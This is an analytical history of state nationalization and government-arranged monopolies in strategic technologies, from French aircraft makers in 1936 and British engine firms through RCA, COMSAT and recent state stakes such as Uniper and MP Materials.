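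Information was even harder to contain. Soviet spies learned a great deal about the American program during the war, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The US government could use the 1946 act to keep American companies out of the field, but not other governments.

The lack of a civilian market also helped. In 1946 no utility owned a reactor and no household depended on nuclear electricity, so state ownership met little resistance from established businesses. The act's ban on private reactors may have delayed a market, but cost and technical difficulty were probably bigger obstacles. The ban ended in 1954, and ten years later the commission had still not declared any reactor commercially practical.

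Once utilities wanted to invest, the government gave up its exclusive ownership of reactors, then of fuel, and eventually sold its enrichment business. The growth of a market seems to have determined who owned the civilian industry. The government continued to license and closely regulate all three because the material was just as dangerous in private hands.

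## Nationalizing existing firms: French aircraft makers and the wider waves

France took over most of its aircraft makers in 1936 and 1937. These were established companies with factories, shareholders, foreign customers and well-known founders, whereas the US government had few private owners to displace when it set up its nuclear monopoly. France is therefore the clearest case of a government taking a strategic technology out of private hands. *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry* (Chapman 1990) covers the takeover and its consequences up to 1950.

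### Why France took over its aircraft makers

The Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and the centrist Radical Party, won the French elections of May 1936 after promising to nationalize the war industries. The promise was popular because many people still resented arms makers' profits from the First World War. Even center-right politicians accepted it, as long as nationalization was limited to arms. France had run state arsenals since the seventeenth century. The Chamber of Deputies voted for the nationalization law on July 17, according to Dassault Aviation's company history *1916-1945*, and the law took effect in August.

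The air minister, Pierre Cot, had a more practical motive. Germany was rearming, and France's airframe makers were too small and scattered for mass production. Air ministers had tried since 1928 to make them merge, with little success. A 1935 decree allowed the government to use its defense contracts to force mergers, but Cot thought the ministry's budget was too small for this to work, which was partly why he turned to ownership. Britain was bringing car companies into aircraft production at the time, but French carmakers were more independent, and Cot considered the industry's structure a more urgent problem than its size.

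Strikes added another motive. In May 1936 aircraft workers occupied their factories, starting the largest strike wave of the Third Republic. The defense minister, Édouard Daladier, argued for nationalization by telling deputies that the strikes had spread in private defense firms but not in the state arsenals.

The owners put up little resistance. They had just signed a separate wage agreement with the unions, which cut them off from other metalworking employers, and their trade association met twice in July without agreeing on a position. Many also expected to profit from the sale. In parliament, only the far right opposed the bill.

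### How the state bought and regrouped the firms

The Senate gave the defense ministries until March 31, 1937 to finish nationalizing firms and limited what they could spend. Cot had wanted 400 million francs to buy out aircraft makers and got 270 million. The three ministries used the law very differently. The navy took over two minor firms and left shipbuilding alone. The War Ministry took over nine munitions firms and ran them as state arsenals. Cot regrouped about 80 percent of the airframe industry into five regional companies, in which the state held two-thirds of the shares and private investors the rest.

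This mixed ownership let the government do more with the money. It also gave successful designers a reason to stay, which mattered because the ministry had too few engineers to run the industry itself. The government still had control because it appointed the chief executives and the Air and Finance ministries had seats on the boards. A sixth company followed in Toulouse in 1937 after a campaign by the metalworkers' union, which was allied with Émile Dewoitine, whose bankrupt firm the new company absorbed.

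Officials inventoried the plants and negotiated a price with each owner. Henry Potez, the most successful manufacturer, owned landing fields, offices and factories worth an estimated 65 million francs. Those of Marcel Bloch, who later took the name Dassault, came to 27.3 million. Together, the two sums equaled a third of Cot's budget. Potez insisted on immediate payment and was the only builder paid before the franc's devaluation in September 1936.

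Both men then went to work for the state. The government nationalized Bloch's company on January 16, 1937. It asked Bloch to run the successor because, according to Dassault Aviation, Cot had no executives qualified for the job. The heads of the new companies earned 300,000 francs a year, and their firms could make a profit of 10 percent over production costs.

Design offices were harder to value than factories because most of their worth lay in the people who worked there. Owners could sell the offices to the state, or keep them and collect about 15 percent of the market value of every aircraft the state mass-produced from their designs. Under a third arrangement, Potez and Bloch leased their research facilities to the national companies they ran and received a percentage on aircraft built from their prototypes. Some senators complained that the ministry had paid too much for too little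 control. France had nationalized most airframe production, but much of the design work stayed private.

The engine makers mostly avoided nationalization. They were less fragmented than the airframe makers and much better at exporting, with six times the foreign sales in the first half of 1937. They were also expensive. The shares of Gnome et Rhône, the largest, were worth 231 million francs, which would have left Cot only 39 million for all the other firms. He instead bought minority stakes in Gnome et Rhône and its rival Hispano-Suiza, each of which gave the Air Ministry and the Finance Ministry one board seat apiece. Cot nationalized only one engine maker, Lorraine, which had about a tenth of the market.

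Several airframe makers also remained private, including Breguet, Amiot and Morane-Saulnier. In August 1939 the government requisitioned Amiot, which was far behind on its deliveries, and put state engineers in charge. Within three years, French governments had used majority ownership, minority shareholding, purchase contracts and temporary seizure in a single industry.

### Did nationalization delay rearmament?

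French critics of nationalization could point to poor aircraft output in 1937. The table gives two counts. Chapman's uses deliveries to the air force for the first two years and the air minister's totals for the next two. Dassault Aviation's covers "rearmament-related production" and is consistently higher, perhaps because it includes more types of aircraft.

| Year | Chapman | Dassault Aviation |
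|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 569 | not given |
| 1937 | 418 | 743 |
| 1938 | about 500 | 1,382 |
| 1939 | 2,277 | 3,163 |
| 1940, to June | not given separately | 2,113 |

Chapman also gives a wartime total of 2,927 aircraft from September 1939 to June 1940, which overlaps with the 1939 figure. Chapman's count was still lower in 1938 than in 1936, while Dassault Aviation's nearly doubled between 1937 and 1938. Both counts rose steeply in 1939.

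Monthly deliveries of warplanes rose from 41 in November 1938 to 176 in May 1939 and nearly 300 in August. Cot's successor as air minister, Guy La Chambre, had promised even faster growth. The Wanganui Chronicle's *FRENCH WARPLANES* (1939) reported that he had told deputies that output had reached 100 in January and would be 200 in April. By November, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *AIRCRAFT PRODUCTION* (1939), La Chambre could say that France had produced more aircraft in ten months of 1939 than in the previous four years.

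Georges Houard, who edited the aviation paper *Les Ailes*, warned in 1936 that nationalization would destroy competition and drive away foreign customers. After France's defeat in 1940, right-wing critics blamed nationalization, along with the forty-hour week and the Communists, for the shortage of aircraft. There is some evidence that nationalization delayed production. The inventories, plant reorganizations and staff changes of 1937 disrupted work, and deliveries to the air force fell by 27 percent that year.

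That figure overstates the damage because 226 of the 418 aircraft were bombers, which take much more work to build than fighters. Chapman cites an estimate that output fell by only 11 percent. An Air Ministry engineer who studied productivity found only one factory that made roughly the same kind of aircraft in 1937 as in 1935. Its hourly output per worker had dropped by 5 percent, which could have had several causes, including changes in bonus pay.

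Money was probably a bigger constraint. France spent only 116 million francs on new aircraft plants and equipment in 1937. The Air Ministry had distributed 2.3 billion by September 1939, and the total reached 4 billion by June 1940. In 1937 France gave its air force a sixth of its defense budget, half the share that Britain gave. In December 1938 La Chambre worried about layoffs for lack of orders, because the air force's commander, General Joseph Vuillemin, did not want more aircraft than the service could crew.

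The main evidence that nationalization helped comes from after the money arrived. In September 1938 La Chambre put Albert Caquot, an engineer who had organized aircraft production in the First World War, in charge of all the national companies. Caquot made their factories specialize. For the Morane 406 fighter, one plant made the tails, a second the wings and a third the fuselages, and a fourth assembled the aircraft. Organizing this among competing owners would have been much harder, and Chapman considers Caquot's reorganization the turning point.

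Comparisons between state and private firms are less conclusive. Cot claimed that the private firm Renault-Caudron needed 40 percent more time and 20 percent more money than a national company to build the same bomber, but he was defending his own policy. The private firms Amiot and Morane-Saulnier fell badly behind, but so did one of the national companies. La Chambre later testified that output depended on a firm's director and not on who owned it.

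The private engine makers also had a mixed record. Gnome et Rhône doubled its monthly output between the end of 1938 and May 1940, but engines were still a bottleneck. Its profit margin rose from 7 percent in 1937 to 20 percent in 1940. The national companies' profits were limited to 10 percent over costs, so on profits, at least, nationalization did some of what its supporters had promised.

Britain expanded its aircraft industry before the war without nationalizing it, so rearmament did not require public ownership. France's takeover probably reduced aircraft production in 1937 and made the expansion of 1939 easier, but both effects look small compared with the effect of the shortage of money before 1938.

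### Gnome et Rhône in 1945

After the defeat, both state-owned and private French aircraft firms worked for Germany. *Working for the enemy*, a business history paper, counts 4,142 aircraft and 12,456 engines produced between July 1940 and August 1944, all of which went to the Third Reich.

After the Liberation, the new government punished some private owners by expropriating their firms. It nationalized Gnome et Rhône by an ordinance of May 29, 1945, which cited the directors' service to the enemy and the need to restore French engine technology. The state paid small shareholders about 500 million francs and confiscated the rest of a company worth five billion. It then combined Gnome et Rhône with Renault's aircraft engine business to form SNECMA, a national engine maker. By the spring of 1946, seven in eight aircraft workers were in the nationalized sector.

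Cot had not nationalized Gnome et Rhône in 1937, largely because he could not afford it. By 1945 the owners had lost their political standing, and price was no longer an obstacle. The takeovers also lasted. Aérospatiale, which descended from the national airframe companies, stayed majority state-owned until the mergers that created Airbus's parent company at the end of the century.

### British takeovers

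Britain left most of its aircraft makers in private hands during the Second World War, but it took over Short Brothers, a maker of bombers and flying boats, in 1943 and Power Jets, a jet-engine start-up, in 1944. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, founded Power Jets with a few partners in 1936 and ran his first jet engine in April 1937. The company was always short of private capital, and by the early 1940s the government was paying for nearly all its work. Larger firms, first Rover and then Rolls-Royce, built its engines in quantity.

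In 1944 the minister of aircraft production, Stafford Cripps, nationalized Whittle's company, Power Jets, for £135,500. Whittle had suggested nationalizing the whole jet engine industry, but Cripps let the established engine makers keep their businesses, and they benefited from Power Jets' research. They did not want a state-owned competitor, and the government soon restricted the former Power Jets to research, which led many of its engineers to resign.

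Power Jets lost its independence because it relied on public money and had no factories or sales to match those of its larger rivals. As with the airplane, the date when the jet engine succeeded is open to dispute. The takeover came seven years after Whittle's first test but a few months before Britain's first jet fighter, the Meteor, entered service in July 1944.

The British government nationalized Rolls-Royce in 1971 because the company had run out of money. Rolls-Royce had agreed to supply a new engine, the RB211, for Lockheed's TriStar airliner at a fixed price, and the engine cost far more to develop than expected. The company went into receivership on February 4, 1971. Edward Heath's Conservative government had come to office promising not to rescue failing companies, but Rolls-Royce engines powered much of the Royal Air Force, so Parliament quickly passed a law allowing the government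 to buy the aircraft engine business.

The government did not buy Rolls-Royce's car business, which went back to private investors in 1973. It owned the engine company for 16 years, under both parties, before selling it on the stock market in 1987. It kept a special share to protect the company from foreign control. The rescue shows that a government hostile to nationalization may still use it when a military supplier is about to fail.

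### The waves of the twentieth century

Nationalizations tend to come in waves. Mexico expropriated its foreign oil companies in 1938. After its takeovers of the 1930s, France nationalized coal, gas, electricity, the largest banks and the carmaker Renault in 1945 and 1946. Between 1946 and 1951, Britain's Labour government nationalized the Bank of England, coal, railways, electricity, gas and steel.

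EBSCO's reference article on the French takeovers of 1936 to 1946 lists the Communists among their main advocates. That description fits 1945 better than 1936. Chapman found that in 1936 most Communist officials were skeptical of nationalization and worried about frightening middle-class voters. Most of the industries in this wave were not new technologies. Governments wanted control of energy, transport and credit, and in France some owners had discredited themselves during the war.

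Most American takeovers in the same years were temporary seizures. President Franklin Roosevelt seized meatpacking and petroleum plants during the Second World War, often because of labor disputes. TBPN Digest notes that some of these seizures continued after the war.

The next wave was mostly in developing countries. In *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (1980), the political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted the times developing countries forced foreign owners to give up their businesses. He treated all the firms a country took in one industry in one year as a single act. He found 511 acts in 76 countries between 1960 and 1976, affecting 1,535 firms. Michael Minor's *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy, 1980–1992* (1994) extended the series to 1992. The annual number of acts peaked at 83 in 1975 and fell almost to zero by the late 1980s.

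In a 1984 follow-up study, Kobrin attributed the decline to governments becoming better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, which gave them less need to own them. Many of the most tempting targets, such as mines and oilfields, were also already in state hands. The count is weak evidence about high technology, though, because a government that seizes a factory dependent on a foreign parent's engineers and designs, unlike one that seizes a copper mine, may end up with much less than it wanted.

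A count of expropriations also cannot show what caused them, because it leaves out the years in which governments took nothing. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), by Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin, includes those years. It uses data on many countries from 1960 to 2006 and compares each country with itself over time. Governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was high and when political institutions were weak.

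In their model, a government that leaves a foreign oil company alone can tax it for years, and the company will probably run the field more efficiently than the state would. If the government seizes the company, it gets all the current profit. When prices are high, that immediate gain can exceed the value of future cooperation, especially if courts and legislatures do little to restrain the government. The British government, by contrast, nationalized Rolls-Royce when the company had no profits to take.

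*Privatization and Nationalization Cycles* (2010), by Roberto Chang, Constantino Hevia and Norman Loayza, uses a model of natural resource industries, along with case studies, to explain why countries switch back and forth between private and state ownership. In the model, state ownership spreads income more equally but weakens the incentive to work and invest, so the better choice depends on commodity prices and the tax system. Bolivia, for example, took over foreign oil interests in 1937 and 1969, opened the industry to private investors in the 1990s, and took back control in 2006. A government that could tax high profits effectively would have less reason to nationalize, which fits Kobrin's explanation.

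In the 1980s, states began to shift from nationalizing firms to selling them, although not all at the same time. Britain nationalized its main aircraft makers in 1977 to form British Aerospace and began selling the company in 1981. France began expanding state ownership that year under President François Mitterrand, whose government took control of Dassault and nationalized several large industrial groups and dozens of banks. France started selling many of them in 1986, after an election brought the right to power.

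William Megginson and Jeffry Netter surveyed the research on these sales in *From State to Market* (2001). By then more than a hundred countries had privatized state companies, and cumulative proceeds had passed $1 trillion in 1999. Most of the studies found that companies became more profitable and efficient after privatization, while the effects on employment varied. But governments may have sold their healthiest companies first, which would make privatization look better than it was.

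### The return of state shareholding

Governments have become more willing to intervene in ownership since 2022, though rarely on the scale of the earlier waves. Uniper, Germany's largest gas importer, faced collapse that year when Russia cut its deliveries and the company had to buy replacement gas at very high prices. Like Rolls-Royce, Uniper was a failing company that the state needed to keep running, and the German government took about 99 percent of its shares. The European Commission approved the rescue on condition that Germany reduce its holding to no more than 25 percent plus one share by the end of 2028.

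The British Steel case is closer to the requisition of Amiot. In April 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to let the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go out, which would have made them very hard to restart. Parliament met on a Saturday and passed an emergency law that allowed ministers to direct the works and order raw materials. Jingye kept its shares, but the government had the final say over whether the furnaces kept running, so the case counts as a takeover by the definition used here.

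The United States has bought stakes in companies that were not about to fail. In July 2025 the Department of Defense agreed to invest $400 million for a stake of about 15 percent in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine. China dominates the production of rare earths, which go into the magnets in motors and guided weapons. The department also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee probably matters more than the shares, because Chinese producers could otherwise drive prices down until the mine lost money.

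The government's "golden share" in US Steel is worth little as an investment, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing plants early. President Trump made the share a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in June 2025. R Street, an American think tank that opposes government shareholdings in AI companies, reports that the administration has already used it to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

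R Street argues that even a small stake can give a government control if officials are willing to use political pressure. Its best example is Renault. In 2015 the French state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15 to almost 20 percent. It then defeated the board's attempt to keep one vote per share, with the help of a law that gave long-term shareholders double votes. R Street also blames the European governments behind Airbus for the A380 airliner's production crisis in 2006, when the French president and German chancellor negotiated over which country would lose jobs. But as R Street concedes, Airbus became a successful rival to Boeing with government backing.

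R Street chose these cases to make a point, and the French engine makers are a counterexample to it. Cot's minority stakes gave the government seats on the board of Gnome et Rhône and a better view of its business, but not control. The company's president, Paul-Louis Weiller, kept opposing the government's labor policy and in 1938 led the private engine makers out of the industry's trade association. The Renault stake carried double votes and the US Steel stake carried a veto, while Cot's stakes had neither. Such legal rights are a better guide to a government's power over a company than the size of its stake.

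## Private monopolies arranged by government: RCA and COMSAT

The US government played a large part in creating the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) and the satellite company COMSAT, but it never owned shares in either. RCA resulted from informal pressure by naval officers in 1919, and COMSAT from a law Congress passed in 1962. Each company dominated its field for years. In both cases, some politicians had tried and failed to have the government own the whole system.

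### The navy's attempt to own radio

In the 1910s radio was mostly used to send Morse code between ships, coastal stations and, increasingly, continents. According to The College of New Jersey's *RCA Timeline*, American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company, had a virtual monopoly in the United States from 1912. That year it took over a rival and went from five coastal stations to more than 60. Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and American naval officers worried that it would dominate radio too.

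The navy took over 59 commercial radio stations when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, much as the government took over the telephones a year later. The navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, wanted to make the arrangement permanent. He had called radio "a natural Government monopoly" in a letter drafted a week before the declaration of war and apparently never sent (Daniels, 1917, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*). His main argument was that radio signals spread in all directions and interfere with one another, so only a limited number of stations could work in one area and a single owner had to control them. He also thought powerful stations were dangerous in the hands of companies under foreign influence.

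Congress did not agree, as Howeth (1963) recounts in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*. In December 1916 Daniels asked Congress to buy all the commercial stations within two years and to license no new ones, but the first hearings ended without a result as war approached. Daniels then used wartime funds to buy the stations of the Californian company Federal Telegraph and the coastal stations of American Marconi, without asking Congress. When the hearings resumed in December 1918, a Pennsylvania congressman accused him of forcing a monopoly on the government. The Republicans, who favored private industry, had just won both houses, and the committee unanimously shelved the bill.

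Aitken (1985), in *The Continuous Wave*, a history of early American radio, points out that interference was a reason for the government to allocate frequencies and license transmitters, which it could do without owning them. Congress took that course in the Radio Act of 1927. In March 1920 the navy returned the seized stations to their owners. White, in *Big Business and Radio (1915-1922)*, writes that Congress also made the navy return the stations it had bought, but Aitken and Howeth treat the sale of Marconi's coastal stations as final. By their accounts, American Marconi's long-distance stations returned to private hands, but the government kept most of the country's coastal stations.

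### The appeal to General Electric

The navy also worried about the Alexanderson alternator, a large spinning generator developed at General Electric (GE). It produced a continuous wave at a single frequency, while early transmitters used electric sparks, which spread their signal over many frequencies at once. From September 1918, one 200-kilowatt alternator at New Brunswick, New Jersey, carried most of the radio traffic between the United States and Europe.

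GE had spent heavily on the alternator, and the Marconi companies were its only large potential customers. In early 1919 they offered to order 24 machines at about $125,000 each. GE also wanted a royalty on the revenue of every station that used one, but the Marconi companies refused and offered an extra $1 million instead.

Commander Stanford Hooper, who ran the navy's radio division, heard about the negotiations from a friend at GE. On April 8, 1919, Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard, the new director of naval communications, met GE's executives in New York and asked them, as patriotic Americans, not to sell the alternator to Marconi. GE's vice president, Owen Young, asked how the company would then recover its money. That afternoon Hooper proposed an American radio company that would buy and use the machines. GE broke off its talks with Marconi the next day.

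Over the next month, GE and navy officials drafted a contract. The navy would hand over its radio patents and protect the new company's frequencies. In return, American citizens would hold 80 percent of the votes, a government representative would attend board meetings without a vote, and GE would need the navy's written consent to sell long-distance radio equipment to anyone else. Early drafts also committed the navy to seek a legal monopoly for the company. GE had this promise removed because it expected Congress to object and thought its technical lead would be enough protection.

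Franklin Roosevelt, who was running the Navy Department while Daniels was in Europe, was ready to sign. But Hooper cabled a superior there for instructions, and Daniels learned of the plan and stopped it. Daniels still preferred government ownership, disliked the look of a private monopoly, and would not sign without the consent of Congress.

GE went ahead without a contract. It knew how to build transmitters but not how to run a telegraph business, so it needed American Marconi's stations and staff. The navy helped by making American Marconi's future look bleak. In July 1919 Hooper told Young that the navy would remove the alternator from New Brunswick before returning the station, which would leave American Marconi with no equipment there that could reliably reach Europe.

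In September British Marconi sold GE its 364,826 shares in the American company. These were only about 18 percent of the authorized total, but thousands of holders owned the rest. Howeth writes that the British directors were reluctant to sell but feared that Congress might ban foreign-controlled stations. GE incorporated RCA on October 17, 1919, and RCA took over American Marconi's business the following month.

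### What the navy could and could not control

RCA's articles of incorporation allowed foreigners to vote no more than 20 percent of its shares, and every director and officer had to be a US citizen. The company also invited President Woodrow Wilson to choose a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings. Wilson approved Bullard, who attended 29 of 32 meetings. These arrangements kept RCA under American control but gave the government no power to overrule its managers.

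They also did not keep the alternator in American hands. Two of the 20 large machines GE built went to British Marconi's station in Wales in the early 1920s, with GE's full cooperation. Others went to Poland and Sweden.

The navy was more successful in ending a dispute over patents. Each of the leading companies held patents that the others needed, so nobody could legally build a complete modern radio system. During the war the government had let manufacturers use one another's inventions and taken on the legal risk itself. In January 1920 the navy urged GE and American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), which owned the Bell telephone system, to resolve the dispute. In July the two companies agreed to share their radio patents, and Westinghouse, GE's main rival in electrical equipment, joined the agreement in 1921.

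The Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) describes how the companies divided the business. Only GE and Westinghouse could make radio receivers, split 60 to 40 between them, and only RCA could sell them. AT&T had the exclusive right to make and sell broadcasting transmitters. GE, Westinghouse and AT&T all took shares in RCA. According to the magazine *Radio Broadcast*, RCA controlled about 2,000 patents by the time federal investigators reported on the industry.

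The navy had hoped that the patent agreements would make vacuum tubes, the key component of newer radios, widely available. But RCA would not sell tubes to competing radio operators or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or its maintenance service. Hooper complained to Young in December 1920 that people at RCA were determined to monopolize radio equipment. Young asked for patience. RCA did not change the policy until 1922, when it attached new conditions.

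A similar quarrel followed over China. In 1921 Federal Telegraph won a contract to build radio stations there, and the navy returned the patents it had bought from the company so that Federal could build them. The navy wanted Federal to compete with RCA across the Pacific. Hooper, who had once offered to help GE get a monopoly, now told an American diplomat that RCA's monopoly was already too strong. But Federal was short of money, and by September 1922 RCA owned 70 percent of the company that was to build the stations. The navy had helped create RCA but had no legal way to direct it.

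### Broadcasting and the settlement of 1932

RCA's founders had planned an international telegraph company. In 1921, RCA earned $2.1 million from transoceanic messages and sold $1.5 million of equipment. Broadcasting then grew rapidly, and by 1924 RCA's equipment sales had reached about $50 million. The navy had seen RCA's monopoly as protection against Britain, but many Americans now saw it as an attempt to control what they could buy for their homes. Time's *A Radio Monopoly?* reported the Federal Trade Commission's finding that RCA had a virtual monopoly of the radio industry.

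In May 1930 the Department of Justice sued RCA and its partners under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. It wanted GE and Westinghouse to give up their stakes in RCA, and it wanted the patent agreements opened to competitors. Losing in court could have ruined RCA, because the Radio Act barred any company convicted of monopolizing radio from holding a station license.

The companies settled in November 1932 through a consent decree, a court-approved agreement in which they admitted no guilt. GE and Westinghouse had to sell their RCA shares within three years, and the patent licenses became nonexclusive. AT&T had already sold its shares by 1923. RCA did fairly well. It kept the factories that GE and Westinghouse had transferred to it in 1930, and the two companies canceled about half of the $18 million it owed them.

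One part of the government had broken up an arrangement that another part had encouraged. The charter that Daniels refused to support might have protected RCA, because Congress would have recognized the company's special position. Aitken argues that without a charter, RCA could claim a public purpose in speeches and advertisements but had no secure defense against a charge of monopoly.

### How much of RCA was the navy's doing?

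Howeth, a retired navy captain, gives the navy most of the credit for RCA. In this account, naval officers stopped an imminent sale and suggested the new company, probably on secret instructions from Wilson. Aitken, who used GE's internal papers, gives more weight to GE's motives.

Wilson's part is uncertain. During a break in the April meeting, Bullard told Young privately that the president wanted the alternator kept out of Marconi's hands, and called this a state secret. Wilson's doctor testified in 1929 that Wilson had wanted to send Young a message about American rights in radio. But Hooper recalled that Bullard had arrived in Washington a few days before the meeting with only a vague warning that something in radio needed attention, and had learned about the alternator from Hooper himself. Wilson probably expressed concern about radio, and Bullard probably turned this into something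 more specific.

Much of the evidence for the navy's version also comes from Hooper. Howeth relied on an unpublished history by George Clark, who wrote the chapter on RCA from Hooper's dictation. Young did write to Hooper in 1922 that Hooper had inspired RCA and that Young and Bullard had merely carried out the idea. Aitken accepts that Hooper was important but notes that RCA, then facing public anger over its tube monopoly, benefited from saying that the navy had founded it.

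GE's papers also show that the sale to Marconi was not imminent. A week before the April meeting, GE's radio sales manager recommended approaching the American telegraph companies because GE and Marconi could not agree on royalties. Ernst Alexanderson, the alternator's designer, said he would rather see Marconi choose another system than have GE accept Marconi's terms. The navy gave GE a patriotic reason to leave a negotiation that many of its people had come to dislike.

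The companies had also considered a monopoly long before the navy intervened. In June 1915 Edward Nally, who ran American Marconi, proposed to GE that the Marconi company have exclusive control of the equipment and of radio operations, and that GE be the sole manufacturer. The following month GE and British Marconi agreed, with a few exceptions, to deal only with each other in alternators, but the agreement had so many escape clauses that neither company had to build or buy any. By 1917 GE had turned against exclusive sales, partly because it doubted that Marconi would make full use of the alternator.

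RCA looked a lot like Nally's plan without the British. GE made the equipment, RCA ran the stations as a separate company, and Nally became RCA's first president. The idea of a joint monopoly therefore cannot have come from the navy.

Pressure from Washington probably did determine the monopoly's nationality. Aitken thinks that GE would have reached some agreement with Marconi if no alternative had appeared. American Marconi would then have gone back to its stations with better transmitters, and GE, which had no experience of running a radio service, would have had little reason to start one. British Marconi had no obvious reason to sell its American shares in 1919 except pressure from Washington. Radio Broadcast's view is that GE formed RCA on its own initiative. This fits the final decision, which GE made without a government contract, but leaves out the pressure that made the purchase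 possible.

### Telstar and the fight over satellites

Four decades later, the US government was worried about an American company, AT&T, which carried nearly all American overseas telephone calls. In 1960 AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch an experimental communications satellite. Its Bell Laboratories built the satellite, Telstar, at the company's expense, and AT&T reimbursed NASA for the launch on July 10, 1962. The whole project cost AT&T about $50 million. Within two weeks of the launch, Telstar had carried live television programs across the Atlantic.

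American officials wanted a global satellite system before the Soviet Union could build one, and AT&T was the company best placed to provide it quickly. But relying on AT&T would have extended its telephone monopoly into space. AT&T also owned undersea cables, so it might have had reason to hold satellites back to protect its cable business.

Politicians proposed three kinds of ownership for the satellite system. Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma introduced a bill to give it to the established communications companies, an arrangement that AT&T favored and would probably have dominated. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee wanted a public authority, like the Tennessee Valley Authority, arguing that taxpayers had paid for the rockets and much of the research. President John Kennedy's administration proposed a private company with a wide range of shareholders, under close government supervision.

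The Communications Satellite Act was a compromise between Kerr's plan and Kennedy's. The House passed it 354 to 9. In the Senate, Kefauver and a small group of allies filibustered the bill until the Senate voted to cut off debate, which it had not done since 1927. The Senate then passed the bill 66 to 11, and Kennedy signed it on August 31, 1962. As with radio, public ownership had determined supporters but nowhere near a majority.

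### COMSAT and INTELSAT

The act reserved up to half of COMSAT's shares for communications companies and offered the rest to the public. COMSAT raised $200 million in June 1964 by selling ten million shares at $20 each. AT&T bought about 29 percent of the company, and RCA was among the smaller buyers. The rules for the board limited AT&T's influence. Of the 15 directors, the communications companies elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No communications company could vote for more than three directors, however many shares it held.

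The government's powers went well beyond its three directors. The FCC regulated COMSAT's rates, made sure other companies could use the system on fair terms, and oversaw its purchasing to ensure competition. If the secretary of state advised that a link to a particular country was in the national interest, the FCC could start proceedings to make COMSAT provide it. The president supervised COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments, and NASA provided its launches at cost. Foreigners could hold no more than a fifth of the shares open to the public, a limit close to the one in RCA's articles.

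COMSAT also represented the United States in INTELSAT, an organization that 11 countries founded in August 1964 to own a global satellite system. COMSAT began with 61 percent of INTELSAT and managed it for the other members. INTELSAT's first satellite, Early Bird, entered service in 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls at once. It stayed above one point on the equator, whereas Telstar had moved across the sky and was within reach of both North America and Europe for only short periods.

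The other members found it hard to accept for long that an American company held a majority of the votes. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes, and INTELSAT took over its own management by the end of the decade. The private company had carried out American foreign policy for about ten years, but it had to share control as other countries used the system more.

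COMSAT's position at home weakened more slowly. In 1972 the FCC opened domestic satellite communications to competition, and RCA launched its own satellite in 1975. AT&T sold its COMSAT shares in the early 1970s. The 1962 act allowed other international systems if the national interest required them, and in 1984 President Ronald Reagan decided that it did. PanAmSat, which the television executive Rene Anselmo founded that year with private money, became the first private competitor to INTELSAT.

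By the late 1990s there was little reason to keep treating COMSAT as a special case. Lockheed Martin, an aerospace and defense company, agreed in 1998 to buy it for about $2.7 billion, but the ownership limits in the 1962 act allowed it to acquire only 49 percent at first. The ORBIT Act of March 2000 removed those limits and required INTELSAT to become a private company. Lockheed completed the purchase that August, and INTELSAT became private in 2001.

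### Informal pressure and statute compared

The government's influence is easier to show for COMSAT than for RCA. In 1962 AT&T had a working satellite, the money to launch more, and most of the telephone traffic that would use them. Without the act, it would probably have led the American system. The act gave that role to a new company in which AT&T could elect at most a fifth of the directors. In RCA's case, the navy pushed GE in a direction that some GE staff already favored.

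Informal pressure was much faster. GE incorporated RCA about six months after the meeting in New York, whereas almost four years passed between AT&T's application to the FCC and COMSAT's sale of shares. But the slower method gave the government enforceable powers. Hooper could only write letters when RCA refused to sell tubes to its competitors, while the FCC could have ordered COMSAT to stop if it had treated other companies unfairly.

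Private ownership suited the government in both cases. Shareholders supplied the capital, and Congress, though unwilling to create a public monopoly, could accept a private one or at least tolerate it for a while. Officials also got most of what they wanted at the start, which was American control of international radio and an American lead in satellites.

Neither RCA nor COMSAT counts as a state takeover by the definition used here. The navy helped move RCA's business from British to American private owners. In creating COMSAT, Congress kept AT&T from controlling a new industry but took nothing that AT&T already owned. A count of takeovers would include only the wartime seizure of the radio stations and the navy's purchase of some of them, and would miss the two decisions that most influenced who controlled these technologies in peacetime.

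Both monopolies ended after the business outgrew the purpose that had justified them. RCA's patent agreements became much harder to defend once millions of people wanted radios, and COMSAT's privileges made less sense once other companies could afford satellites. Their legal form affected how long this took. RCA's informal arrangements lasted about 13 years because the Department of Justice could challenge them under an existing law. COMSAT's special status was written into a statute, and Congress didn't remove the last limits on who could own it for 38 years.

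## Wartime research contracts and government-built rubber plants

During the Second World War, the US government paid for a huge expansion of science and industry but left most of the work to universities and private companies. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) bought research by contract and owned little when the war ended. The synthetic rubber program, by contrast, left the government owning almost a whole industry, which it then took ten years to sell.

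### How the OSRD bought research

President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in June 1941 and put Vannevar Bush in charge. It paid for work on radar, rockets, penicillin and malaria drugs, and it managed the early research on the atomic bomb until the army took over. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, describe the war as the first American emergency in which mobilizing science was a major part of the government's response. The later version of their paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, notes that people who want to repeat the wartime effort often cite the Manhattan Project, although atomic fission was only one of dozens of programs the OSRD started.

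Committees of civilian scientists, each responsible for a field such as radar or explosives, chose the projects. Many requests came from the army and navy, but the scientists could also propose projects themselves. A committee then picked a contractor without competitive bidding, usually the laboratory it thought most capable. Once Bush approved, the OSRD's contract office settled the terms. A typical contract named a problem to investigate and a date for the final report but did not specify a device, so researchers could change their approach without renegotiating.

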